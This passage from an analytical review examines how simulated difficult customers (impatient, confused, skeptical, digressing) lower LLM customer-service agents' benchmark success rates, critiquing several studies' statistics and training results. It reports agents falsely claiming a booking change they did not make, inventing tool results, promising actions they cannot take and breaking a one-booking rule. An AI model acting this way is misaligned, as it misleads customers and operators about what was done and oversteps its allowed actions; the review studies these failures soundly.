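With one run per task, pairing reduces the number of runs needed from about 1,560 to about 1,100. The reduction is modest because about two-thirds of the variation in GPT-4o's ECom-Bench results came from differences between runs of the same task, which pairing can't remove. For a more consistent agent with a σ² of 0.05, the number needed would drop to about 345.

Repeating tasks reduces this remaining noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) found that variation between runs is usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons of models. In an example using a programming test with 164 problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs alone lowered this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

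For a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks is still better than repeating the same ones, as Mustahsan and colleagues also show. Under the assumptions in the table, fewer than 32 tasks would never be enough to detect a 5-point fall, however often the tester repeated them, and ECom-Bench used only 20 tasks. A 10-point fall is much easier to detect. Running 97 tasks three times each would be enough, and τ-bench has 115 retail tasks.

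Testers need repeated runs anyway to measure pass^k. When they calculate the uncertainty, they should treat each task as one observation, because ten runs of one task give little information about other tasks. In Miller's example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large.

Even if no trait has any effect, each comparison has a 5% chance of appearing significant. A tester who compares seven difficult customers with one baseline customer has up to a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent. PersonaChatBench tests eight personas on 14 models, or 112 comparisons, so five or six false alarms would be normal without a correction.

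The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For seven comparisons the threshold becomes about 0.7%, and the tester needs about 60% more runs to keep the same power. If the main analysis covers only the three average effects, the increase in runs falls to about a third. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, handles paired results, repeated runs and corrections for multiple comparisons.

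## How far success rates fall in larger tests

The ECom-Bench experiment, with one agent and 20 tasks, was too small to measure the effect of any single trait precisely. Larger tests from 2026 cover more agents, more kinds of service and, in one case, tens of thousands of conversations. In the tests that include a baseline for comparison, most agents do worse with difficult customers. The size of the drop is harder to establish, because the baseline customer is often unclear and one benchmark has no published baseline scores.

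### Four traits, four agents and four kinds of service

τ-Trait, He and colleagues' version of τ-bench with steered customers, tests how agents cope with skeptical, confused, impatient and incoherent people. Llama 3.1 8B plays every customer. The benchmark adds telecom and telehealth to τ-bench's airline and retail domains. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the new domains' databases and wrote their tools, 17 for telecom and 22 for telehealth, and the researchers checked the tools by hand. People wrote the first tasks for these two domains, and a language model expanded the set to 35.

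The agents were GPT-4o (2024) and GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and GPT-5 (all 2025). Each agent attempted each task three times with each kind of customer. The table gives the percentage change in each agent's success rate when the customer had a given trait.

| Domain | Agent | Average | Impatient | Confused | Skeptical | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GLM-4.5 | −13.2 | −12.8 | −16.9 | −11.0 | −12.2 |
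| Airline | GPT-4o | −5.7 | −4.4 | −5.0 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| Airline | Kimi K2 | −8.7 | −6.2 | −9.5 | −11.8 | −7.1 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | −20.4 | −22.5 | −19.2 | −22.5 | −17.5 |
| Retail | GLM-4.5 | −2.1 | −2.6 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | −28.1 | −25.9 | −34.2 | −29.2 | −22.9 |
| Retail | Kimi K2 | −30.0 | −31.2 | −45.7 | −21.9 | −21.4 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | −39.6 | −62.6 | −44.1 | −23.3 | −28.3 |
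| Telecom and telehealth | GLM-4.5 | −5.5 | −3.9 | −16.8 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-4o | −12.8 | −16.9 | −14.0 | −11.5 | −8.7 |
| Telecom and telehealth | Kimi K2 | −12.2 | −14.7 | −18.1 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-5 | −19.9 | −11.5 | −30.0 | −24.5 | −13.5 |

The success rate fell in 46 of the 48 comparisons. In the other two, GLM-4.5 did very slightly better with skeptical customers. GPT-5, the newest agent, had the largest average fall in every group of tasks, and its 62.6% fall with impatient retail customers is the largest in the table.

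These changes are relative, meaning they are percentages of the original success rate. With an unsteered Llama customer, GPT-4o solved 55.0% of the retail tasks. If that was the starting point, its average fall of 28.1% took it to 39.5%, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The same drop from 90% would be a relative fall of 17%.

He and colleagues give absolute baseline scores only for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's relative fall of 62.6% is hard to interpret. It could mean a drop from 80% to 30%, which is a loss of 50 percentage points, or from 60% to 22%, a loss of 38.

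Their summaries of the results also differ from the table. The July 2026 conference version gives average falls of 4% to 20% in its abstract and a maximum fall of 46% in its introduction and conclusion. He and colleagues give average falls of 2% to 30% in the abstract of their June 2026 preprint. The preprint's range and the 46% maximum match the table if GPT-5 is left out, when the averages run from 2.1% to 30.0% and the largest single fall is 45.7%. The researchers may therefore have added GPT-5 late and left parts of the text unchanged. The 4% to 20% range doesn't match the table's averages with or without GPT-5.

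Chance could explain many of the individual figures. With 35 tasks and three runs of each, the difference in success rate between two customers has a standard error of about 6 points, assuming that results vary between runs about as much as GPT-4o's did in ECom-Bench and that a trait's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. For an agent that normally succeeds 45% of the time, a fall would have to be at least 26% in relative terms to be statistically significant. Only one of the 16 figures for telecom and telehealth is that large.

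The four traits in each row also share a baseline, so if the baseline runs scored high by chance, all four would look harmful. Chance is still unlikely to explain a fall in all twelve averages.

Success rates fell most in retail, by 25% on average across the four agents, compared with about 12% in airline tasks and 13% in telecom and telehealth. Scoring may partly explain the difference. In some airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request and change nothing, so if the customer gives up early, the database is still in the correct state and the agent passes.

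### An unclear baseline and some uncooperative customers

The percentages in τ-Trait compare performance "before and after" adding the trait, but the paper never clearly states which simulated customer was used for the "before" measurement. It could be Llama without the trait vector, which would be a fair baseline, or the ordinary τ-bench customer, which is played by a different model. The example conversations in the appendix compare a customer steered with the trait vector to the ordinary τ-bench customer.

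The choice of baseline matters because changing the customer's model can alter the score even when the customer has no added trait. When unsteered Llama replaced GPT-4o as the customer, the GPT-4o agent's success rate in retail fell from 60.4% to 55.0%, a relative fall of 9%. If the baseline was the ordinary GPT-4o customer, the swap alone could account for almost a third of the agent's 28.1% fall in retail. In the airline domain, the same swap raised the success rate from 35.2% to 40.0%, so it would have hidden part of the trait's effect.

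In the appendix's example, an airline customer called Omar Davis wants to move all his business-class bookings to economy and find out how much he has saved. The instruction describes Davis as emotional and a bit angry but willing to cooperate, so even the ordinary customer isn't entirely calm. In the ordinary run, Kimi K2 finds five business-class bookings, lists them and asks whether to downgrade them all. Davis agrees, and the run passes.

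The steered customer, Davis, is skeptical and starts by asking, "Why should I even bother giving you all these details?" Kimi K2 asks for a user ID and a booking number, and mistakenly calls the change an upgrade. Davis corrects the mistake and gives the user ID, but objects to giving the booking numbers.

The agent could have used the user ID to look up the bookings. It later makes a tool call that sets the cabin on one of them to business, but tells Davis that it has changed the cabin to economy and saved $6,594. Davis then ends the conversation, apparently with the other four bookings unchanged.

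The agent and the customer both contributed to this failure. The agent asked for information it could have found and reported a change it hadn't made. The customer left after hearing about one booking, although the instruction covered all the bookings. He et al. present the conversation as an example of an agent that isn't persistent enough, because the customer would have given the information if the agent had kept asking.

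That explanation doesn't fit the conversation with the confused telehealth patient in the same appendix. The patient wants a follow-up appointment with a Dr. Garcia. The agent finds the patient's record and the doctor's schedule, then offers three dates. The patient asks about September 23 instead. The agent first says it is free, then apologises because the date has passed and offers four others. When the patient asks for a list of the next steps, the agent provides one and again asks the patient to choose a date, but the patient ends the conversation without choosing.

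The agent made a mistake about the date, but it couldn't have booked anything, because the rules require the patient's explicit agreement. The goal alignment check that Shim and colleagues use would probably exclude a run like this, since the customer never supplied a usable date. The study by He and colleagues reports no such check, so its figures include an unknown number of failures that the customer caused.

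### Requests rewritten in advance

The same researchers found much larger falls when they used rewritten messages instead of a live simulated customer. They took 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model makes the correct tool calls over several turns. A steered model rewrote the user's messages to express a trait, and a program checked each call's function and arguments against the correct ones.

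| Trait in the wording | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skepticism | −64.4% | −80.0% |
| Confusion | −67.8% | −70.0% |
| Impatience | −40.7% | −48.3% |
| Incoherence | −50.9% | −66.7% |
| Average | −55.9% | −66.3% |

These are relative changes too, and He and colleagues don't give the scores behind them. Each percentage for GPT-4o equals a whole number divided by 59, and each one for Kimi K2 equals a whole number divided by 60, which would fit baseline success rates of 59% and 60%. If so, confused wording took GPT-4o from 59% to 19%, and skeptical wording took Kimi K2 from 60% to 12%.

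The rewriting was supposed to preserve the user's intent, but the researchers report no check that it also preserved the details. Suppose the original message is "Move budget.xlsx to the archive folder" and the skeptical version is "Are you sure you can move that file without losing it?" The second message is about the same job but no longer names the file or the folder, so no agent could make the correct call from it. Asking for the missing names wouldn't help, because the messages are fixed in advance.

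Lost details would explain why these falls are so much larger than those in conversation, where GPT-4o's falls averaged between 5.7% and 28.1%. They would also fit the results for impatience, which lowered both agents' success rates the least. An impatient person can still name the file, while a skeptical or confused one may ask a question instead of making the request. Bas and Novak found that steering the same Llama model made its answers less relevant, which is another reason to suspect that details were lost.

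A test of coding prompts suggests that tone alone has a smaller effect. In *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, neutral prompts produced the highest average correctness score, 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. Sarcasm lowered the score by 9.0% (to about 5.35), politeness by 4.7% and threats by 1.5%. The comparison is only rough, because coding differs from customer service and the test used no simulated customers. Still, an 80% fall after skeptical wording looks more like the result of missing information than a reaction to tone.

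The researchers could settle this by checking whether each correct argument still appears in the rewritten messages. For arguments that the agent has to work out, they could ask people to identify the right call. The tasks that people get right and the agent gets wrong would show how much the wording affects the agent.

### Emotional customers in ten domains

τ-Emotion-Bench, which Singh and colleagues published in October 2026, has newer agents and many more tasks. There are 580 in total, 70 each for airline, retail, telecom and telehealth and 50 each for six other domains, including banking and cinema bookings. The tasks are also longer than those in τ-bench, with an average of 6.5 tool calls in the correct solution compared with 3.0.

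The agents attempted every task three times with Qwen3-235B as the emotional customer and three times with GLM-5.2. The table gives averages over the ten domains for the four strongest agents and for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

| Agent | Success rate, Qwen3-235B as customer | Success rate, GLM-5.2 as customer | Pass^3, Qwen3-235B as customer | Pass^3, GLM-5.2 as customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
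| GLM-5.3 | 51.9% | 78.6% | 31.7% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9% | 77.5% | 32.2% | about 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 49.3% | 74.1% | 26.1% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.9% | 73.6% | 27.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.6% |

GLM-5.3 solved 66.5% of the tasks in all three runs with one simulated customer and 31.7% with the other, although the tasks and emotional instructions were the same. Its ordinary success rate differed by 26.7 points between the two customers, more than the 18.3-point gap in ECom-Bench between the customer with no difficult traits and the one with all three.

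The change varied by domain. GLM-5.3's pass^3 rose from 2.9% to 40.0% in telecom and from 14.0% to 76.0% in travel when GLM-5.2 played the customer, but its success rate on school tasks fell from 65.3% to 57.3%.

One possible cause is that Qwen3-235B makes more mistakes as a customer than GLM-5.2, as Yano and colleagues found in Japanese. It may also leave conversations more readily. GLM-5.3 might have a small advantage when a model from its own family plays the customer, since it gained more from the change than the other agents in the table and overtook DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Singh and colleagues conclude that the choice of simulator affects absolute scores but not their main findings, and the same four agents lead with both customers. But a difference this large is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how often an agent will succeed.

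Most of the tasks are solvable. For 565 of the 580, at least one of 18 models succeeded at least once, and a person playing the agent completed some tasks that every model had failed. Impossible tasks therefore can't be the main explanation for the low scores, though the customer may have made success impossible in individual conversations.

None of these scores measures the effect of emotion. Singh and colleagues describe a "substantial performance degradation" with emotional customers, but they don't report any scores for versions of the tasks without the emotion. An agent that succeeds half the time with emotional customers might do no better with neutral ones, because the tasks are long and the rules are complicated.

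Some of the low scores almost certainly have a cause other than the customers' emotions. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, solved 75.3% of the school tasks but only 1.4% of the retail tasks when Qwen3-235B played the customer. When GLM-5.2 played the customer, it solved 92.0% of the school tasks and 3.3% of the retail tasks. Both domains include emotional customers, so a gap this wide probably comes from a problem with the retail tools or rules.

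Running the neutral versions would help, but the simulator's instructions would complicate the comparison. Customers with an emotional instruction must show the emotion "aggressively" in every message and let it influence how much information they share. Only these customers may leave when dissatisfied. Removing the emotional instruction would therefore make the customer calmer and probably more forthcoming, but it would also remove the option to leave. To isolate the effect of emotion, the tester would have to give both customers the same rules about leaving and sharing information.

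Singh and colleagues also plot success rates for each family of emotions, but a difference between two emotions could be due to the domains they were tested in. The 50 basketball tasks use only two emotions, both from the same family, while the airline tasks use 16 from all five families.

### Eight personas in almost 50,000 conversations

In September 2026, Khedar and colleagues reported on the largest collection, 64,698 conversations with eight personas, including a tech-savvy customer, a budget-conscious one and one prone to errors. Their PayPal system generates personas from numeric trait scores. A language model judged whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal.

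The main result comes from the largest part of the collection, 49,331 conversations based on 312 scenarios from 17 projects. The agent achieved the goal for 67.0% of customers with the "tier-1" persona, who know what they want and supply complete details, compared with 51.2% of budget-conscious customers. Each persona had at least 400 conversations, so this 15.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

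A difference in tasks is a more likely explanation for the gap between budget-conscious and tier-1 customers. Khedar and colleagues don't say that every persona had the same scenarios or an equal mix of them. If budget-conscious customers had more payment disputes and tier-1 customers had more simple purchases, the gap would partly reflect the difficulty of disputes. They also don't name the agent model, and they acknowledge that they haven't had people check whether the simulated customers are realistic.

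The same problem is clearer in a second comparison, which was meant to isolate emotion. In disputes, where the system raises the customer's frustration, the "power user" persona rejected or questioned the agent's replies 23% more often than at checkout, and conversations were 1.4 turns longer. But people have more to argue about in a dispute even if their mood is the same, so these figures don't measure the effect of frustration alone.

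The results for vagueness are more useful. The system chooses how clearly the customer phrases the opening request independently of the persona, so comparing simple openings with vague ones is probably fairer than comparing personas. A simple opening might be "Dispute this charge", while a vague one might be "something's not right with my account".

| Persona | Simple | Medium | Complex | Vague | Fall from simple to vague |
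|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-savvy | 72.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 54.8% | 17.3 points |
| Budget-conscious | 58.4% | 53.7% | 47.2% | 39.1% | 19.3 points |
| Error-prone | 61.2% | 56.8% | 48.9% | 36.5% | 24.7 points |

In Khedar and colleagues' tests, vagueness lowers the agent's success rate by 24.7 points with the error-prone customer and 17.3 points with the tech-savvy one, so the gap between the two personas grows from 10.9 points to 18.3. They describe the fall as 15 to 18 points for every persona and conclude that vagueness and persona have separate effects that add up, but these figures don't support either claim. A plausible reason for the larger fall with the error-prone customer is that this customer also gives wrong answers when the agent asks what the vague request means.

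### Where the results agree

Across these tests, agents fairly consistently succeeded less often with difficult customers. In τ-Trait, all four agents had lower average success rates with difficult customers in every group of tasks. Vague openings led to fewer successes with all three personas for which Khedar and colleagues report results. The ECom-Bench results show the same pattern, and the agents tested by Devanathan and colleagues did worse with all 13 kinds of difficult customer than with a cooperative one. The tests' weaknesses differ enough that a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the falls.

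The most harmful trait varies between tests. Averaged over the twelve rows of the τ-Trait table, confusion lowers the success rate by 21.6%, impatience by 17.9%, skepticism by 14.4% and incoherence by 12.1%. For GPT-5, however, impatience is the most harmful trait in retail and the least harmful in telecom and telehealth. It is also the least harmful for both agents in the rewritten function-calling tasks. In ECom-Bench, vagueness lowers the success rate most, while low patience lowers pass^3 most.

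Traits that make customers withhold information may lower success rates more than traits that mainly affect tone. The results for confusion in τ-Trait and vagueness in the other two tests fit this idea, but the evidence is weak. The confusion vector also makes the customer angry and distrustful, and incoherent messages, which should be hard to understand, caused the smallest falls in success rates in τ-Trait.

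The size of the effect varies widely with the type of service and the agent model. In τ-Trait, GPT-4o's success rate fell by an average of 5.7% with airline customers and 28.1% with retail customers. With the same retail customers, GLM-4.5's success rate fell by 2.1% and GPT-5's by 39.6%. A company therefore can't apply a figure from one of these tests to its own service, even if it uses the same agent model.

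We can also learn little from these results about the strongest closed models of late 2026. The newest closed agent in τ-Trait is GPT-5, from 2025, and all the agents in τ-Emotion-Bench are open models. But Devanathan and colleagues tested agents running on the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, and their results suggest that newer models don't necessarily solve the problem.

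## How difficult customers make agents fail, and what training changes

Most of these tests report how often agents failed, but not what went wrong in the conversation. Shim and colleagues also counted particular mistakes, such as bookings never made and tool results the agent invented, so their study can help check some of the explanations. They tested five agents, all 2024 or 2025 models, on 89 MultiWOZ tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks, with four runs of each. GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, and the results include only runs in which the customer supplied every necessary fact.

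Each cell in the table gives the success rate on MultiWOZ, followed by the one on τ-bench.

| Agent | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 41.7 | 89.3 / 39.5 | 90.7 / 45.1 | 88.2 / 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 / 12.0 | 16.9 / 10.0 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 26.7 / 8.8 | 14.7 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 / 41.4 | 62.4 / 36.8 | 57.3 / 32.3 | 69.4 / 37.6 | 69.9 / 39.3 |
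| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 / 27.9 | 47.2 / 26.6 | 27.2 / 20.4 | 41.0 / 24.8 | 26.1 / 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 / 21.8 | 54.8 / 18.5 | 49.4 / 14.7 | 47.5 / 17.8 | 48.6 / 16.4 |
| Average relative fall | | 12.3% | 29.1% | 10.6% | 17.7% |

The success rate fell in 38 of the 40 comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell the least, never by more than 6 points. It may have had an advantage because it also played the customer, and EIBench found that models rank higher when they talk to themselves.

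Difficult behaviour may also do more harm when the agent depends on the customer for information. Shim and colleagues adapted their difficult customers to ColBench, in which the agent questions someone about a Python function and then writes it. GPT-4.1-mini's score on ColBench fell from 50.3% to 45.4% when the customer was impatient. In MINT, the agent answers set questions and the simulated person only gives feedback. On one of MINT's question sets, GPT-4.1-mini scored between 50.6% and 54.1% with every kind of person, including the cooperative one. However, Qwen3-30B's score fell by about 6 points with impatient people even in MINT.

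### Impatience: apologies and lost time

All five agents apologised more to impatient customers. On MultiWOZ, the share of agent messages containing an apology rose from 1% to 14% for GPT-4.1-mini, from 3% to 25% for Qwen3-30B and from 16% to 35% for Llama. In the conversation with the customer who wanted a Welsh restaurant, the agent replied three times with an apology and an offer to help but no new suggestion. Each reply used one of the 30 steps allowed in a run.

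Shim and colleagues propose that this becomes a loop in which the apology delays the task, the delay makes the customer angrier, and the agent apologises again until it runs out of steps. They say that models with higher apology rates lost more, but the MultiWOZ results don't fit this claim well. GPT-4.1-nano apologised the most (36% of messages), and its success rate went up. Qwen3-235B apologised slightly less than GPT-4.1-mini (12% against 14%) but lost 8.4 points, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 2.0.

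Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because the simulated customer gets angry when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. An agent that is already struggling will therefore face more anger and have more to apologise for.

The agents did run out of steps more often. The share of Llama's MultiWOZ runs that failed at the limit rose from 22% to 35%, nearly as much as its success rate fell. If the additional runs that failed at the limit would have succeeded with more steps, the limit would account for almost all of the effect of impatience on Llama. The researchers repeated the test with 50 steps, but only for Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-nano. The table shows how each kind of customer changed the success rate, in percentage points, compared with the cooperative customer.

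| Customer's behaviour | Qwen3-30B, 30 steps | Qwen3-30B, 50 steps | GPT-4.1-nano, 30 steps | GPT-4.1-nano, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible requests | −1.1 | +2.2 | −6.7 | −6.5 |
| Digressions | −21.1 | −13.2 | −13.8 | −9.9 |
| Impatience | −7.3 | −6.8 | +3.1 | −3.1 |
| Incomplete messages | −22.2 | −13.5 | −8.9 | −5.9 |

Impatient customers reduced Qwen3-30B's performance almost as much with 20 more steps as before. The extra steps removed roughly a third of the loss from digressions and incomplete messages, so the step limit seems to matter more for those customers than for impatient ones. This pattern is tentative because each figure has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, even if all the runs are independent. Llama, whose performance fell the most with impatient customers, wasn't retested with the extra steps, so the step limit may still explain much of its fall.

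GPT-4.1-nano's 3.1-point gain with impatient MultiWOZ customers is probably due to chance. The gain is about one standard error, and it became a loss with 50 steps. It also became a small loss, from 39.1% to 37.1%, when Shim and colleagues added 143 simpler tasks with only one type of booking. On τ-bench, the same agent's score fell from 12.0% to 8.8%, just under two standard errors.

In τ-Emotion-Bench (Singh et al., 2026), empathetic replies were associated with a higher share of follow-up questions in every group of models, which fits the idea that sympathy takes time. Empathy was also associated with lower success when the customer was happy, and with small gains in some groups when the customer was sad. The study didn't experimentally vary the agents' empathy, though, so a difficult conversation could have produced both the sympathy and the questions.

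### Incomplete messages: the agent fills the gaps

One MultiWOZ customer opens with "Looking for a" and eventually asks for a table for seven at a restaurant called Backstreet Bistro. The agent replies that the restaurant takes at most six people, and asks whether to reduce the party or split it between two reservations. The customer sends another unfinished message, "Split group into". The agent doesn't ask how to divide the group. It books one table for six people and another for the seventh, although its instructions allow only one restaurant booking per customer.

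An agent can also handle the same kind of message well. When a τ-bench customer who wants to exchange an air purifier writes "Exchange to large r", the agent names the two large models in stock and asks which one the customer wants.

Shim and colleagues link incomplete messages to a mistake that is less visible to the customer. A tool accepts certain parameters, named fields such as the day or the number of people, and agents sometimes fill in fields that don't exist. GPT-4.1-mini did this 0.52 times per MultiWOZ conversation with cooperative customers and 1.05 times with incomplete messages. For Qwen3-30B, the figure rose from 4.78 to 6.44. Failures to make any booking of a required type also rose, from 6 to 27 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 229 to 418 for Qwen3-30B.

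On τ-bench, no agent averaged more than 0.1 invented parameters per conversation with any customer. Shim and colleagues suspect that documentation explains the difference from MultiWOZ. A τ-bench agent starts with a full description of every tool in its prompt, while a MultiWOZ agent has to request the descriptions through three helper tools. An agent that skips this step has to guess what a tool accepts.

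This is plausible, and incomplete messages did lower success rates more on MultiWOZ. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and rules, so a fair test would add the MultiWOZ documentation to the prompt and rerun the same tasks. GPT-4.1-mini also invented parameters when customers digressed, averaging 1.16 per conversation, slightly more than when customers' messages were cut off.

### Impossible requests: promises and invented results

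A customer wants a British restaurant in the east of Cambridge for seven people on Saturday, and a train to Birmingham on Sunday. The agent finds one match, the Grafton Hotel Restaurant. The customer then asks for a private dining room and to order Beef Wellington in advance, but the agent can't arrange either.

Instead of saying so, the agent promises to ask the restaurant, which it can't do, and asks the customer to hold on. It also says it can't access train bookings, although it has a tool for them. The customer keeps asking for news, and the conversation ends after 22 customer messages without a table or train booked.

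Shim and colleagues found that agents do two things more often when customers make impossible requests. One is to ask for documentation they have already read. GPT-4.1-mini did this 0.02 times per conversation with cooperative customers and 0.57 times with customers who made impossible requests, and Llama's rate rose from 1.29 to 1.91. The researchers consider this a main cause of the failures because each repeated request uses a step.

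Repeated requests are more likely a sign that the agent is stuck than the main reason it reaches the step limit. GPT-4.1-nano made only 0.26 more repeated requests per conversation, while the share of its runs that failed at the step limit rose from 15% to 26%. Even if all the additional repeats came from the additional failed runs, they would amount to two or three steps in each, which seems too few to explain the failures.

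The other behaviour is inventing a tool's result instead of calling the tool. The evidence for it is stronger but comes from one agent. Qwen3-235B invented an average of 0.33 results per MultiWOZ conversation with cooperative customers and 1.13 with customers who made impossible requests. Its missing bookings rose from 59 to 127, and its success rate fell by 15.4 points. The link would be firmer if the published counts showed that the invented results and the missing bookings occurred in the same conversations.

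On τ-bench, all five agents made more database changes that weren't part of the correct solution. The count rose from 91 to 119 for GPT-4.1-mini and by 7 to 13 for the others. An agent that can't do what the customer asks may do something else instead, which would fail the run even if the customer seemed satisfied.

### Digressions: the task left undone

James Kovacs, a τ-bench customer, wants to exchange a bookshelf for a camera and keeps bringing up sport and photography. The agent correctly explains that the shop doesn't exchange one type of product for another, and suggests a return. Then it finds that the order's status is "processed", not "delivered", so it can't accept the return.

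The agent then says it will check with its team, which it can't contact, and discusses altitude training, wearable devices and cryotherapy. It also promises to order the camera, although it can't place new orders. By the end, the customer has confirmed the return and the new order several times, and the agent has completed neither.

Digressions caused the largest average fall in performance. The error counts indicate fairly clearly that the extra failures came mainly from actions the agents never took, rather than actions they got wrong. On MultiWOZ, missing bookings rose from 59 to 189 for Qwen3-235B and from 121 to 209 for Llama. On τ-bench, all five agents more often left out a database change that the task required, and GPT-4.1-mini's count rose from 176 to 243. All five also made fewer required changes with a wrong value.

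The reason they didn't take them is less certain. The conversation may distract the agent from its task or take too long. GPT-4.1-nano, which received the most complaints about ignored remarks, failed by reaching the step limit in 44% of its MultiWOZ runs with digressing customers, compared with 15% with cooperative ones.

A rule in the simulator makes the customer complain, and the complaints can replace what the customer would otherwise have said about the task. Some are also unfair, as when Kovacs accuses the agent of ignoring a comment about winter training that it had agreed with. A talkative customer who didn't mind being ignored would probably cause a smaller fall, so the 29.1% figure reflects the combined effect of digressing and taking offence.

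### Giving up on the customer

He et al. present the conversation with Omar Davis, the skeptical τ-Trait customer who resisted giving booking numbers, as one of many in which an agent isn't persistent enough. They don't report how many there were, or how often customers gave the information when an agent asked again.

Persistence may also be the wrong remedy here, since Kimi K2 could have found the bookings with Davis's user ID. Asking again would help only when the agent needs something from the customer that isn't in the company's records, such as a choice between two refunds.

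Agents can also give up by handing the customer to a person. Shim and colleagues did not allow this in their main experiment. The table gives the number of hand-overs in their earlier τ-bench test, out of 240 conversations for each combination of agent and customer.

| Customer's behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 17 | 16 | 27 |
| Impossible requests | 58 | 39 | 78 |
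| Impatience | 87 | 54 | 75 |

Impatience would probably have had a much larger measured effect in the main τ-bench results if the tool for handing customers over had been available. Without it, GPT-4.1-mini lost only 0.4 points with impatient customers. When it had the tool, it handed customers over in 36% of the impatient conversations and 7% of the cooperative ones. τ-bench would usually mark an unnecessary hand-over as a failure, because the agent hasn't made the required change.

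The researchers had excluded eight tasks because the right answer was to hand the customer over. They ran these separately, four times each with each type of customer. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 30 of 32 runs with cooperative customers, 30 with impatient customers and 23 with customers who made impossible requests. Impatience may therefore make this agent hand over too many customers without making it miss the ones it should hand over, but eight tasks are too few to be sure.

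### Does anger make agents invent answers?

Wang and colleagues suggest that anger pressures agents into making up answers, but they published no counts to test this. Counts from Shim and colleagues give the idea little support. With impatient customers, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30B invented no tool results, and Llama invented at most 0.03 per conversation. Only Qwen3-235B showed a substantial increase, from 0.33 to 0.57 on MultiWOZ, and it invented nearly twice as many with merely chatty customers.

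The count covers only invented tool results, so it could miss a false statement in an ordinary message, such as Kimi K2 telling Davis that it had changed a booking to economy. The customer's anger also follows delays and refusals, so even Qwen3-235B's increase could be a response to a conversation that was already going badly rather than to the anger.

Singh and colleagues had Qwen3-235B classify the faults in 6,961 failed runs by eight models in τ-Emotion-Bench, which simulates emotional customers. The most common fault was misreading the customer's request or a tool's result (15.9% of faults), followed by taking actions in the wrong order (13.7%) and calling a tool with wrong values (12.9%). Invented information doesn't seem to be the main problem here either. It was most prominent in the basketball domain, where it made up 10.7% of faults. Ignoring the customer's need for reassurance accounted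 for less than 1.7% of faults in every domain.

The researchers didn't classify failures with neutral customers, so these figures describe how agents fail with emotional customers but can't show how emotion changes their behaviour. The claim that anger causes hallucinated replies is so far a guess, with some support from one agent on one benchmark.

### Training on cooperative customers

Companies often train a small model on their own conversations because it costs less to run than a large one. If those conversations are mostly easy, the model may not learn how to handle a difficult customer. To test this, Shim and colleagues collected 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations between a GPT-4.1-mini agent and cooperative simulated customers, then trained three small models to reproduce each of the agent's steps. The models' success rates with cooperative customers were mostly below 4% before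 training, and all three exceeded 90% afterwards.

The researchers then retrained one of them, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B, on two mixtures that included difficult customers, keeping the number of conversations the same. In the equal mixture, 40% of the conversations had cooperative customers and each kind of difficult customer had 15%. The other mixture raised the share of incomplete messages to 30% and lowered the other three kinds to 10% each.

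| Customer in the test | Trained on cooperative only | Equal mixture | More incomplete messages | GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% | 91.6% | 92.7% |
| Impossible requests | 61.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| Digressions | 83.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| Impatience | 85.1% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% | 88.2% |
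| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% | 86.6% | 90.0% |

The model trained only on cooperative customers did about as well as GPT-4.1-mini when customers were cooperative, but its score fell 30 points when they made impossible requests. It repeated documentation calls 1.86 times per conversation with impossible requests, compared with 0.07 times with cooperative customers. Its training conversations probably contained few requests that it had to refuse.

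Shim and colleagues say that training on cooperative customers made such mistakes worse than in untrained agents. But they compare the small trained models with the five larger agents, not with the same small models before training. Even this comparison doesn't always support their claim. With incomplete messages, the trained Qwen2.5-3B invented 0.86 parameters per conversation, fewer than any of the five.

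Mixed training had a clearer benefit. With the equal mixture, the average performance gap between cooperative and difficult customers shrank from 16 points to about 8. Performance with cooperative customers did not fall, even though the model trained on fewer than half as many of them. Most of the improvement came from impossible requests. Adding more incomplete messages improved performance with those customers but slightly reduced it with others, so the two mixtures had nearly the same average. The researchers suggest equal shares as a default, and a larger share for any type of customer a company particularly needs to serve well.

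All of this training and testing used the same simulator. The test tasks were new, but the same modules made customers digress or lose their temper, so a model could learn habits that work only with those modules. For example, it could learn that the simulator always generates three impossible requests for each customer who makes them. Shim and colleagues didn't test the trained models with people or with another simulator.

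### Training with emotional customers

Singh and colleagues did use a second simulator. Their method, Tracer, produces training conversations for agents in the following way:

1. Language models work out which tools can sensibly follow one another in each domain, and the researchers check the result by hand.
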